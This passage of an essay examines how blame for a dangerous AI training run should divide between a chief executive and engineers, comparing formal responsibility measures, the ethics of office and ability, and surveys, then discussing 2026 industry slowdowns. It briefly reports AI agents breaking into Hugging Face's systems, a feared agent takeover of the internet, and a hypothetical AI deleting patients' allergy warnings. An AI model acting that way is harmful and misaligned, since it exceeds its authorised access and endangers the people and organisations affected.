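Jubb similarly worries that making people pay for things simply because they easily can would, as a general principle, discourage them from doing valuable things. Liability for mistakes can have the same effect. If doctors had to pay the full cost of every medical mistake, they would refuse to perform riskier procedures, and patients who needed those procedures would suffer.

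But blaming people for their contributions also creates bad incentives. An executive can reduce her visible contribution by leaving the work to others and learning as little as possible about it. If she gives up a veto to escape blame, she is plausibly to blame for giving it up. In any case, the effects of blaming people are a poor guide to what they deserve. A school might not punish pupils who own up to breaking windows, because it wants them to be honest, but they are still to blame for the damage.

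A more serious difficulty for the contribution view is determining how much an executive contributes. Jubb imagines a concentration camp guard so incompetent that the camp may hold fewer prisoners than it would without him. On one understanding, his contribution is negative, but he is still liable because he was trying to help run the camp. Jubb thinks a chief executive's role and her power to direct a company likewise make her responsible for what it does.

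Jubb is discussing who should pay for a harm, but the guard is clearly to blame for something too. Supporters of the contribution view could blame him for what he tried to do rather than for the prisoners' captivity. The chief executive is a harder case for them, because her decisions did help to produce the harm. If blame depends on how much a person contributed, they need a way to measure each person's contribution.

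### Chockler and Halpern's measure

The usual legal test of whether an act caused an injury is whether the injury would have happened without it. This test gives the wrong answer when there are more causes than the outcome needs. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, he would still have won if any one of his voters had abstained, so according to the test no vote was a cause of his victory.

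*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, uses a definition of cause that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001. Roughly, an act is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would depend on it under some suitable change to the other circumstances. In an 11–0 election, each vote is a cause of the victory, because the result would have depended on it if five of the other voters had chosen the losing candidate.

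Chockler and Halpern then count the fewest other changes needed to make someone pivotal, so that a change in that person's conduct alone would change the outcome. If that number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In the 11–0 election, *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters is already pivotal, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. Anyone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

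Suppose that the AI company's training run needs the chief executive and at least six of the ten engineers, that all eleven take part, and that nobody else could replace them. The run would stop if the chief executive alone refused, so she is already pivotal and scores 1. An engineer would become pivotal only if four others dropped out, leaving the minimum of six, so *k* is 4 and each engineer scores 1/5.

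Now suppose that three companies run projects like this one and that any one of the projects is enough to cause the harm. A chief executive becomes pivotal only if both rival projects stop. That takes two changes, because each rival's chief executive could stop its project by refusing. A chief executive's *k* is therefore 2, and her score is 1/3. An engineer becomes pivotal only if both rival projects stop and four colleagues drop out. That takes six changes, so the engineer scores 1/7.

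The chief executive can still halt her own company's work as easily as before, but her score is only a third of what it was. Even if her rivals would in fact continue, which is a separate question, it is doubtful that she is only a third as much to blame. By the same measure, Mumford and Anjum's two assassins, who each put a lethal dose of poison in a drink, score 1/2 each if both doses work together, although the second poisoner does not halve the guilt of the first. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American law also often holds that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury.

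The scores also depend on how we describe what happened. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a simple model that leaves out whose rock arrived first, they score 1/2 each. In a more detailed model, Suzy scores 1 and Billy scores 0, because we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. But if we rule out the scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy misses, because his aim was perfect, Suzy's score falls back to 1/2.

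The same choice arises if one company's model does the harm before its rivals' models can. The company's chief executive scores 1 if we may hold fixed that the rivals' models did no damage, and 1/3 if we may not. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* observes that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which causal model is right. The theory clarifies these disagreements but does not settle them.

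Chockler and Halpern define blame separately to account for uncertainty. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

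An engineer at the AI company might similarly be unsure how many colleagues are taking part. She may think it equally likely that all ten engineers are working on the run or that only six are, including her. Her degree of responsibility would be 1/5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so her degree of blame is the average, 0.6, whichever is true. We can also base the calculation on what she should have known, so that she can't escape blame by ignoring the safety review.

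This measure covers only part of moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They say, for example, that to judge President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Japan, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their degree of responsibility.

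Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. This is some evidence that ordinary judgements are sensitive to whether a person was pivotal, but it does not show whether people treat being pivotal as part of a person's contribution or as a separate reason for holding them responsible.

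### Coleman's power to prevent action

Other measures describe the power that a group's rules give its members, whatever the members do. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed members' formal power to initiate or prevent action. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, explains how to calculate the power to prevent action. The calculation starts with every combination of members whose support would be enough for the group to act. A member's index is the fraction of these that would no longer be enough if that member withdrew.

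At the AI company, a sufficient combination consists of the chief executive and six or more of the ten engineers. Six engineers can be chosen in 210 ways, seven in 120, eight in 45, nine in 10, and all ten in 1, which makes 386 combinations. The chief executive is necessary to all of them, so her index is 1. An engineer can stop the run by withdrawing only if exactly five of the other nine support it. Those five can be chosen in 126 ways, so each engineer's index is 126/386, or about 0.33.

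The engineers score higher on Coleman's index than on Chockler and Halpern's measure because the index gives equal weight to every combination, including those in which several engineers refuse. Their score on the index would still be 0.33 if only six engineers had taken part, although each of the six would then have been pivotal and scored 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Coleman's index therefore describes a person's position better than their part in a particular harm.

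The two measures also differ in a race between companies. Suppose that each of three executives can bring about the harm alone. There are seven combinations of one or more executives, and each is enough for the harm. An executive can prevent the harm by withdrawing from only one of these combinations, the one where they act alone, so each executive has an index of 1/7. If all three go ahead, each scores 1/3 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

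Coleman also measured the power to initiate action, which is the fraction of insufficient combinations that would become sufficient if the member joined. In the race, the only insufficient combination is the one with no executives in it, so each executive has an index of 1. Each can certainly cause the harm but can rarely prevent it. The chief executive who needs six engineers can always prevent her company's run, but her joining would make only 386 of 1,662 insufficient combinations sufficient, so her index for initiating it is about 0.23.

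### Shares that add up, and shares of the work

None of these scores is a share of a whole. In the company with ten engineers, for example, Chockler and Halpern's scores add up to 3. The Shapley–Shubik index does give shares, which add up to 1. If the eleven people join the project in a random order, a person's index is the chance that their arrival gives the project everyone it needs. The chief executive is equally likely to arrive after any number of engineers from none to ten, and she completes the group if at least six are already there. That is true in five of the eleven cases, so her index is 5/11, or about 0.45. The engineers divide the other 6/11 equally and get about 0.05 each.

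*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the same mathematics, the Shapley value, to measure responsibility. It criticises Chockler and Halpern's measure for considering only the smallest group through which a person could have changed the outcome. Suppose Carol could have stopped a project together with either Ann or Bob, but Ann and Bob could not have stopped it without her. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all three 1/2, although Carol belongs to both pairs that could have stopped the project. The Shapley value gives her 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

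*Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (Koki and Leonardos, 2018) notes that there is no agreement on which index of voting power is right. After the June 2012 election, Syriza had almost 24 per cent of the seats but only 12 per cent of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index, the same share of power as a rival party with far fewer votes.

We could instead measure how much each person put in. Jubb would divide the cost of a polluted river in proportion to the waste each factory released, so a factory that released 20 per cent of the waste would pay 20 per cent of the cost, even if a quarter of the total waste would have been enough to kill all the fish. If the chief executive spends 100 hours on the training run and ten engineers spend 990 hours each, the chief executive's share of the 10,000 hours is 1 per cent and each engineer's is 9.9 per cent.

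| Measure | Chief executive | Each engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, one company | 1 | 0.20 |
| Chockler and Halpern, three companies | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Coleman's power to prevent action, one company | 1 | 0.33 |
| Shapley–Shubik index, one company | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Hours worked, one company | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Hours worked seem a poor measure of the chief executive's contribution, since a decision that takes her a minute may start months of work. But the size of a contribution can matter in other cases. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100 pounds, and it collapses. They think the person who dumped more may bear greater responsibility, and they suggest giving larger contributions more weight.

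Their suggestion does not work for this porch. It would have held if either load had been missing, so both people are pivotal and score 1, with or without the weights. (Chockler and Halpern give the unweighted scores as 1/2 each, which does not follow from their definition.) The weights would matter if the porch could hold only 50 pounds. Either load alone would then have broken it, and the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

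### Counting power twice

Blaming the chief executive beyond her causal share because she had the power to stop the run can count that power twice, depending on how her share is measured. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, her share is already five times an engineer's, only because her refusal alone would have stopped the run, so adding blame for that power would count it again. If her share is instead her proportion of the hours worked, it leaves her power out, and adding blame for it would count it only once.

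People who use different measures of causal contribution can seem to disagree about blame when they do not. Suppose a chief executive and an engineer are equally at fault, and the chief executive's causal share is five times the engineer's on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Ada uses that measure and thinks that blame is proportional to causal share when people are equally at fault, so she thinks the chief executive deserves five times as much blame. Ben treats each person's participation as an equal contribution, but thinks the chief executive deserves five times as much blame because of her power. They agree about how much more the chief executive is to blame, even though Ben says that power adds blame beyond a person's causal share and Ada denies it, because "beyond a person's causal share" has no fixed meaning until we choose a measure.

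Supporters of the contribution view who use Chockler and Halpern's measure accept that a person's power to prevent a harm can increase their blame, and object only to counting that power again. Supporters who treat each person's participation as equal can deny that power matters in itself. They then have to defend the judgement that a chief executive who could have stopped the run is no more to blame than an engineer who could not, if the two are equally at fault.

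In the original version of the central question, the twelve people enter approval codes, replacements are ready for the engineers, and the twelve causal shares are assumed to be equal. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the chief executive a score of 1. An engineer also scores 1 if we can hold fixed the fact that no replacement entered a code, just as we could hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we cannot, because a replacement would have stepped in, we must also suppose that no replacement was available. The engineer then scores 1/2, and the shares are no longer equal. To ask whether power adds blame when causal shares are equal, we therefore need a measure that treats each code as the same contribution, whatever a refusal would have achieved.

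## Whether ability or office raises blame

In the approval-code example, nobody at the AI company has the job of stopping unsafe training runs, so the chief executive differs from the engineers only in what her refusal would achieve. Real chief executives usually have both the power to stop such runs and the job of doing so. They hold an office, meaning a position with an assigned duty to watch over or stop certain conduct. If a real chief executive seems especially to blame for letting a dangerous run go ahead, the reason may be that she could have stopped it, or that stopping it was her job.

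If a leader of AI development is to blame because of her job, she could reduce her blame by handing oversight to a safety department, and a famous researcher with no management duties would bear little blame. If she is to blame because of her ability to prevent harm, the handover would not reduce her blame, and the researcher's influence would increase his.

### The case for office

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas treated office as decisive in whether someone who fails to prevent a theft has to compensate the victim. In *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he considers who besides the thief owes compensation. Some people help to cause a theft directly, for example by ordering it or sheltering the thief. Others cause it indirectly by not preventing it, but they owe compensation only if they were both "able and bound" to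 prevent it. A ruler whose neglect lets robbers prosper therefore has to pay, because his office binds him to stop them, but a traveller who sees a robbery and rides on does not.

Aquinas points out that rulers receive their income in return for preserving justice. He also answers the objection that nobody has to risk death to protect someone else's property. A private person who resists a thief may well be killed, he says, but rulers run no great danger because they have public authority. This answer depends on ability as much as on office. A ruler who had lost all his soldiers would still collect taxes, but resisting robbers would be as dangerous for him as for anyone else.

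The article is about compensation, which Aquinas separates from guilt. Elsewhere in *Restitution*, the set of eight articles that includes this one, he explains that a theft leaves the victim with too little, which restitution corrects, and is also a sin, which a judge may punish. The traveller who owes no money may therefore still deserve criticism for riding on. Aquinas gives good support to the view that office affects who has to pay, but much less to the view that only office-holders are to blame.

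He also does not require everyone to hold an office. People who command a theft always owe compensation, and so do people whose consent was necessary for it. The chief executive fits both descriptions if she orders the run and it needs her approval. She would not be excused because her contract had no terms about safety.

Another argument that office raises blame is that other people rely on whoever holds it. When a hospital assigns a nurse to watch a patient's monitor, the other nurses attend to someone else. By accepting the task, she has made the patient more dependent on her. Goodin's health visitor, whose job was to detect neglect, was in a similar position.

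### Officials and the problem of many hands

Large organisations complicate this, because so many people contribute to what they do. Dennis Thompson (1980), an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. The usual solutions are to hold either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible, but Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead ask of each official whether their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2004) writes in *The Problem of Many Hands* that, on these criteria, one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionately larger share of compensation.

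High rank alone therefore doesn't make anyone blameworthy, but office can still affect how we apply the criteria. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) gives the example of an oil company executive who may have contributed less to a spill than the managers and workers on the rig. If his failures were a dereliction of duty, we may still legitimately cite him as one of the spill's most important causes. Office also limits the excuse of ignorance. It is enough that the executive should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make mistakes likely, even if he didn't foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure.

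Ability matters for Thompson too. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they contributed causally to it, and that the degree of their responsibility depends on how far they could have acted otherwise. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. The oil industry's regulators may have had to permit deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to demand more spending on safety. Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible. So the replaceable engineers cannot use it, even if they were less able than the chief executive to change the result.

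*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) warns that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others at fault often stops there. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, so that people know whom to blame if the overseers fail. The proposal would work much better for overseers who can make changes than for those who can only recommend them. An adviser whose board ignores good advice has done nothing wrong, although his title may make him convenient to blame.

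### The case for ability

A bystander who walks past a child drowning in a pond has no job that requires her to rescue the child, but few people would accept that as an excuse. So a person can be to blame for failing to prevent a harm without holding any office.

The bystander does hold an office if every duty counts as one, since every human being has a duty to rescue others in an emergency. But then the claim that blame requires office means only that blame requires a duty, which those who base blame on ability already accept. She has that duty because the child is in grave danger and she can save him with little sacrifice.

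Holding an office is not enough for blame either. If thieves tie up a lifeguard and a swimmer then drowns, the lifeguard is not to blame for the death. Although it was his job to save the swimmer, he was unable to.

These examples show that ability can matter even when a person holds no office, and that holding an office may not be enough if the person is unable to prevent the harm. They don't show which of the two makes a person *more* to blame. To find out, we have to vary one while keeping the other the same.

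### Varying power and post separately

Ruth and Owen are safety officers at different AI companies, and both have the job of reviewing training runs. Ruth can block a run, whereas Owen can only send a recommendation to a chief executive who he knows will ignore it. Each reads an alarming review and approves the run to please colleagues.

Both neglected their jobs, but only Ruth failed to stop a run she could have stopped. Like the executive who knows she has the final say, she also disregarded a weightier reason than her counterpart did. That is a good case for blaming her more, and the extra blame cannot be based on office, because their duties of review are the same.

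Owen still has other things to answer for. He could have told the board, warned a regulator or resigned. If he keeps his title while knowing that nobody reads his reports, he may do harm by leading outsiders to believe in a safeguard that does not exist.

The next two cases keep the power to prevent harm the same and vary the post. Claire's job is to monitor an AI system that manages hospital records. Tom writes payroll software for the same company but happens to have the same access to the system. One night Claire is alone in the office when an alert shows that the system is deleting patients' allergy warnings. She could shut it down in ten seconds, but she goes home. On another night, Tom is alone when the same alert appears, and he also goes home.

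Both are gravely to blame. Claire may be somewhat more so, because she also broke an agreement with her employer and let down the hospitals that relied on her. But this seems to add little to the blame both bear for ignoring a danger to the patients that they understood.

Suppose instead that the alert appears only in a log, which Claire is supposed to check every hour and Tom has no reason to open. Neither opens it, and patients die. Claire is to blame and Tom is not, even though either could have opened the log and stopped the system. Office makes a large difference here because it gives Claire a duty to look for danger, while Tom has a duty to act only if he learns of it.

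Office can also increase the sacrifice morality requires. A firefighter may have to enter a smoky building that a neighbour could reasonably refuse to enter, even if both are equally likely to rescue someone. The firefighter accepted the risk in return for pay and training, and the town planned on that basis. If both stay outside, the neighbour may have an excuse that the firefighter lacks.

All twelve people at the AI company have read the safety review, so a duty to look for danger would not explain any difference in blame between them. If each of them could also refuse without losing much, an oversight role could add to a person's blame mainly through a breach of trust. Most of any remaining difference would then have to come from what each person could achieve.

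To test this, suppose the board transfers formal responsibility for safety from the chief executive to the chief scientist but leaves her the power to cancel any run. If the chief scientist hides the review from her, she may have a good excuse for letting the run go ahead. But if she reads it and does nothing, the transfer hardly reduces her blame, because she can cancel the run as easily as before. The chief scientist is more open to blame than he was before the transfer, mainly for failing to object and to use whatever power he has to delay the run.

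### Influence without authority

Senior researchers are often more like Tom than Claire, because they can affect a dangerous project even though overseeing it isn't their job. An account that bases blame only on office would overlook much of what they could do.

Some researchers have power because of rare skills. If only one researcher knows how to keep a large training run from failing halfway, her refusal may delay it by months. She can lose this power quickly. Once she has written down her methods or trained two colleagues, the company can manage without her, even though her job title is the same. If she sees the danger only then, she can't be blamed for failing to delay the run, but she can be blamed for continuing to work on it. If she saw the danger earlier and trained her replacements anyway, she gave away a power she had reason to use.

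Reputation prevents harm less directly. A celebrated scientist who resigns in protest doesn't stop the project by doing so, but the resignation may persuade colleagues to refuse to work on it, or a government to investigate. The chance of this is hard to estimate, so the scientist may honestly misjudge how much power they have. Staying can also help the project, since a respected name reassures investors and new recruits. In that case the scientist is contributing to the project as well as not using their influence against it.

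The ability to prevent harm is more likely to create a duty when a person knows about the danger. Suppose a junior researcher is the only one to notice that the main safety test was faulty, and she can reduce the danger by sending one message. The discovery gives her a special duty to act, even if checking the test was another team's job. If she warns the chief executive, who then ignores her, most of the responsibility for acting on the warning passes to the chief executive. She may still have to tell someone else if the danger is serious enough.

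A researcher's lack of formal authority may be a good defence against the charge of failing to cancel a project, but it is a much weaker defence against the charge of failing to speak. It is therefore not a complete defence, but a reason to examine what the researcher could have done.

### Experiments on roles and blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) proposes a model of how people assign blame. When people notice that someone has caused something bad, they consider whether it was intentional. If it was, they look at the person's reasons. If it was not, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether the person could have, and they assign blame only if they think or take for granted that both are true.

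The model thus includes both obligation and capacity. Malle and colleagues note that capacity can strengthen obligation, as when knowing about a risk creates a duty to take special care. They found plenty of evidence that capacity affects blame, but little direct evidence about obligation, because most experiments describe someone who obviously had a duty. The training run fits both branches of the model. The decision to start it is intentional, so people would ask about the chief executive's reasons. But the harm is an unwanted result, so they would also ask whether she should and could have prevented it.

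Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, tested how rank affects judgments of responsibility. They surveyed 602 people in and around Washington, 597 in Moscow and 600 in Tokyo. Everyone heard four stories of wrongdoing at work: a factory dumped waste, engineers tested a car inadequately, a laboratory missed a drug's side effect, and a newspaper suppressed news of pollution. The researchers randomly varied whether the main character was a subordinate or a middle-ranking authority, and whether he acted alone, went along with colleagues or obeyed a superior. People rated his responsibility from 0 to 100. The average ratings for the drug story were as follows.

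| City | Technician, acting alone | Senior scientist, acting alone | Technician, obeying | Senior scientist, obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 81.1 | 82.8 | 54.9 | 77.6 |
| Moscow | 79.6 | 86.3 | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Tokyo | 80.0 | 88.0 | 47.3 | 77.5 |

Rank made little difference when the characters acted alone. When they acted under orders, the technician's rating fell by 26 to 33 points, while the scientist's fell by only 3 to 11. The factory and car stories showed a similar pattern. This suggests that in these cases high rank mainly removes an excuse, rather than adding responsibility when a person has no excuse.

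However, the orders differed in how much choice they left. In the factory story, a vice president told the manager to save money, whereas the manager told the foreman to dump the waste. Hamilton and Sanders acknowledge this difference and say that rank and freedom of action go together in real organisations. Their survey therefore cannot show whether people were responding to the manager's office or to his greater freedom to choose.

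The newspaper story was an exception. An editor who suppressed the news on his own initiative received 12 to 15 points more than a reporter who did the same. Unlike the others, this story involved a failure to reveal a harm that another company was causing, so rank may matter more for omissions. Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, found a related pattern in three experiments. People generally thought it worse to cause harm by an act, such as lying, than by an omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth. The gap was smaller when the person had a role with more responsibility, perhaps because keeping quiet seems closer to lying when someone has a duty to inform you.

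Gibson and Schroeder (2003), in *Who Ought to Be Blamed?*, found that people in leadership roles received more blame for an organisation's failures than people lower down, but no more credit for its successes. Greater perceived influence alone would not explain this difference, because we would expect it to increase both blame and credit. The result makes more sense if people expect leaders to do well and so give them little credit when they do. It does not show whether people expect this because of the leader's power or because of the post.

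### Trying to separate role from causation

Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, tested whether people blame managers more only because managers cause more. They gave each of 209 people recruited online a story about a company that installs a cheap spare part, which increases pollution in some versions and reduces it in others. Usually a technician suggests the part and the manager decides, but in the reversed version the manager suggests it and leaves the decision to the technician. Both characters say that they do not care about the environment. Participants rated both on seven-point scales.

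When the environment suffered, participants blamed the manager more than the technician, even if the technician had made the decision. When the technician had decided, their ratings of how far each character had caused the harm did not differ significantly. When the environment benefited, participants tended to praise the technician more. The interaction between role and outcome had a partial eta squared of 0.22, so it accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in the ratings that the other effects left unexplained. Who made the decision had a much smaller effect on this pattern, with a partial eta squared of 0.027.

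The experiment also replicated the difference between bosses and employees that Kaspar and other researchers had found in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. But the manager still has power in the reversed story. He proposes the change, chooses to let the technician decide, and could presumably overrule him. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that this is why participants thought he had caused as much harm as before. They also say they cannot tell whether the results depended on the characters' powers, their places in the hierarchy or what people expect of a manager. The results are therefore consistent with either office or power increasing blame.

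Holding a post is easier to separate from having the power to prevent a harm when the leader arrives after it has happened. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, gave 56 American and 60 Japanese students a story about a pupil who got food poisoning because a school cook forgot to refrigerate some eggs. Some students read that the principal had run the school for five years, and others that the principal had taken over after the incident. All of them rated how far they agreed that the principal was responsible, from 1 ("I don't think so") to 4 ("I think so").

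The long-serving principal's average responsibility rating was 2.17 among the Americans and 3.00 among the Japanese, while the newcomer's was 1.29 and 2.16. The difference between the two principals was large in both groups, at about 1.1 standard deviations for the Americans and 0.8 for the Japanese. Both groups held the principal who had been in charge and could have prevented the poisoning more responsible. But the Japanese students gave the newcomer, who could not have prevented it, about as much responsibility as the Americans gave the long-serving principal.

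Zemba and colleagues examined whether these students might have meant only that the new principal had a duty to improve the kitchen. They surveyed 325 residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, about an accident involving a speeding delivery driver whose manager took over afterwards. People who rated the new manager as more responsible were also more likely to say that he should apologise and lose money, but hardly any more likely to say that he should improve safety training and monitoring. They seem to have blamed him as a representative of the company, which they could not easily punish directly.

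### What these findings can show about who deserves blame

The blame people placed on the new manager and the new principal is hard to justify, because neither could have prevented the harm or had any duty to do so when it happened. If some people blame leaders as symbols of their organisations, a widespread feeling that an AI company's chief executive is especially to blame may partly reflect her prominence. Before relying on that feeling, we should check whether people would still have it if she had been appointed the day after the run.

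Agreement among participants does not settle whether ability or office should raise blame. *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace* reported broadly similar judgements in three countries. An earlier comparison, *Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983), replicated most of the results of a Detroit survey in the Japanese cities of Yokohama and Kanazawa, although the Japanese gave more weight to people's roles and the Americans to their deeds. The main results are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one place. But people in many places could share the same mistake, and where they differ, a survey cannot show which group is right. Willemsen and colleagues say that their experiment describes how people assign responsibility and does not directly show how they should.

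Such research can still improve a philosophical argument. Many examples meant to show that power matters compare a manager with a subordinate, who also differ in role, freedom and apparent causal contribution. A better test would adapt the approval-code example so that two people hold the same job and differ only in what a refusal would have achieved. If participants blamed the two equally, that would weaken the claim that ordinary moral thinking treats power as a separate ground of blame. If they blamed the more powerful person more, we would still need to find out whether they were counting power in its own right or as part of that person's causal share.

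## What AI executives and senior researchers can stop

The chief executive in the approval-code example can prevent the harm by refusing. A real AI leader resembles her only if refusing would have the same effect. Real leaders answer to boards and owners, and they compete with companies at home and in China, so a refusal may not be enough.

Leaders often defend their work by arguing that others would carry on without them. Some mean that they lack the power to change the outcome, because a rival would soon build a similar model if they stopped. Others mean that stopping would make matters worse, because the rival would be less careful. These leaders are claiming to have power and to be using it well, so they need evidence that they are more careful than the rival.

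### What one company can stop

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from that month to January, without waiting for its rivals to delay their own work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

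Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. If developers immediately used each new model to build the next, models could soon improve faster than people could check the results.

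Most of the company's work can continue under both measures. The delay applies to pretraining, not to all research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the company could stop all work for six weeks and still do as much in the rest of the year as it would have done in 92 weeks at its old pace.

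Outsiders also cannot see what schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead. That is some reason to believe the announcement, but a report from someone who had inspected the training schedule would be stronger evidence.

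Even a modest delay weakens the excuse that others would carry on, because part of the delay's benefit does not depend on them. If Anthropic uses a six-week delay to make its weights harder to steal, a thief is less likely to get the model, whatever OpenAI does in the meantime. If it also aligns the model better, the model is less likely to break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Rivals can cancel only the benefit of giving the world more time before any company builds a model that capable.

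It is harder to judge how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By one estimate from June, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working would increase the length of the tasks its models could complete by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Still, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved them too, but executives who say that investors would never tolerate a short delay now have to account for this case.

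In August 2026, OpenAI also said it would develop its Astra model more slowly because of cybersecurity concerns, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Two of the leading companies have now slowed important projects on their own within four months, but neither has shown that it could stop for a year.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

A chief executive can halt work only while the board, the owners and the staff go along with it. These groups can quickly change who is in charge, as they did at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, an arrangement meant to let the directors put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Four of the six directors made the decision, including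 Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

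The directors had the formal power to remove Altman but could not make their decision last, because his staff and a rich investor could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. A chief executive who ordered a long halt might meet the same resistance. If the board would replace her the next day with someone who restarted the run, she would be in much the same position as the replaceable engineer.

This comparison is limited because the directors did not say they were stopping a dangerous project and gave the staff little explanation. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. People who had read an alarming safety review might support a halt. A chief executive who has never proposed a halt to her board can only guess how it would respond. Even if the board dismissed her, finding a successor would take time and attract attention.

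Some leaders have less reason to fear dismissal than others. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so nobody there can easily remove him. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing in September 2026 that every AI company has "the ability to take its own actions" to make sure it trains its models safely. He can hardly claim later that he lacked that ability himself. Demis Hassabis, by contrast, chairs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, so people above him can overrule him.

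Leaders can also strengthen or weaken their own power to halt. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Karpf (2026) had already objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The money may pay for safety work, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic helps choose its directors. But if public shareholders later press for speed, Amodei will bear some responsibility for that pressure, because he led the company when it went public.

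### Slowing down together

Most leaders would prefer a slowdown that included their rivals. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On 12 September Amodei published a plan for such a slowdown. He considered it urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

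Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei said explicitly that this pacing did not mean halting training.

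The heads of three rival companies endorsed the plan within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

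Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and none of the three said how much slower he would go. Their agreement still weakens the excuse that others would carry on. Before 12 September, each could say that his main rivals would never consider slowing down. After that, he could say so only of Meta, Chinese companies and others who had not joined in.

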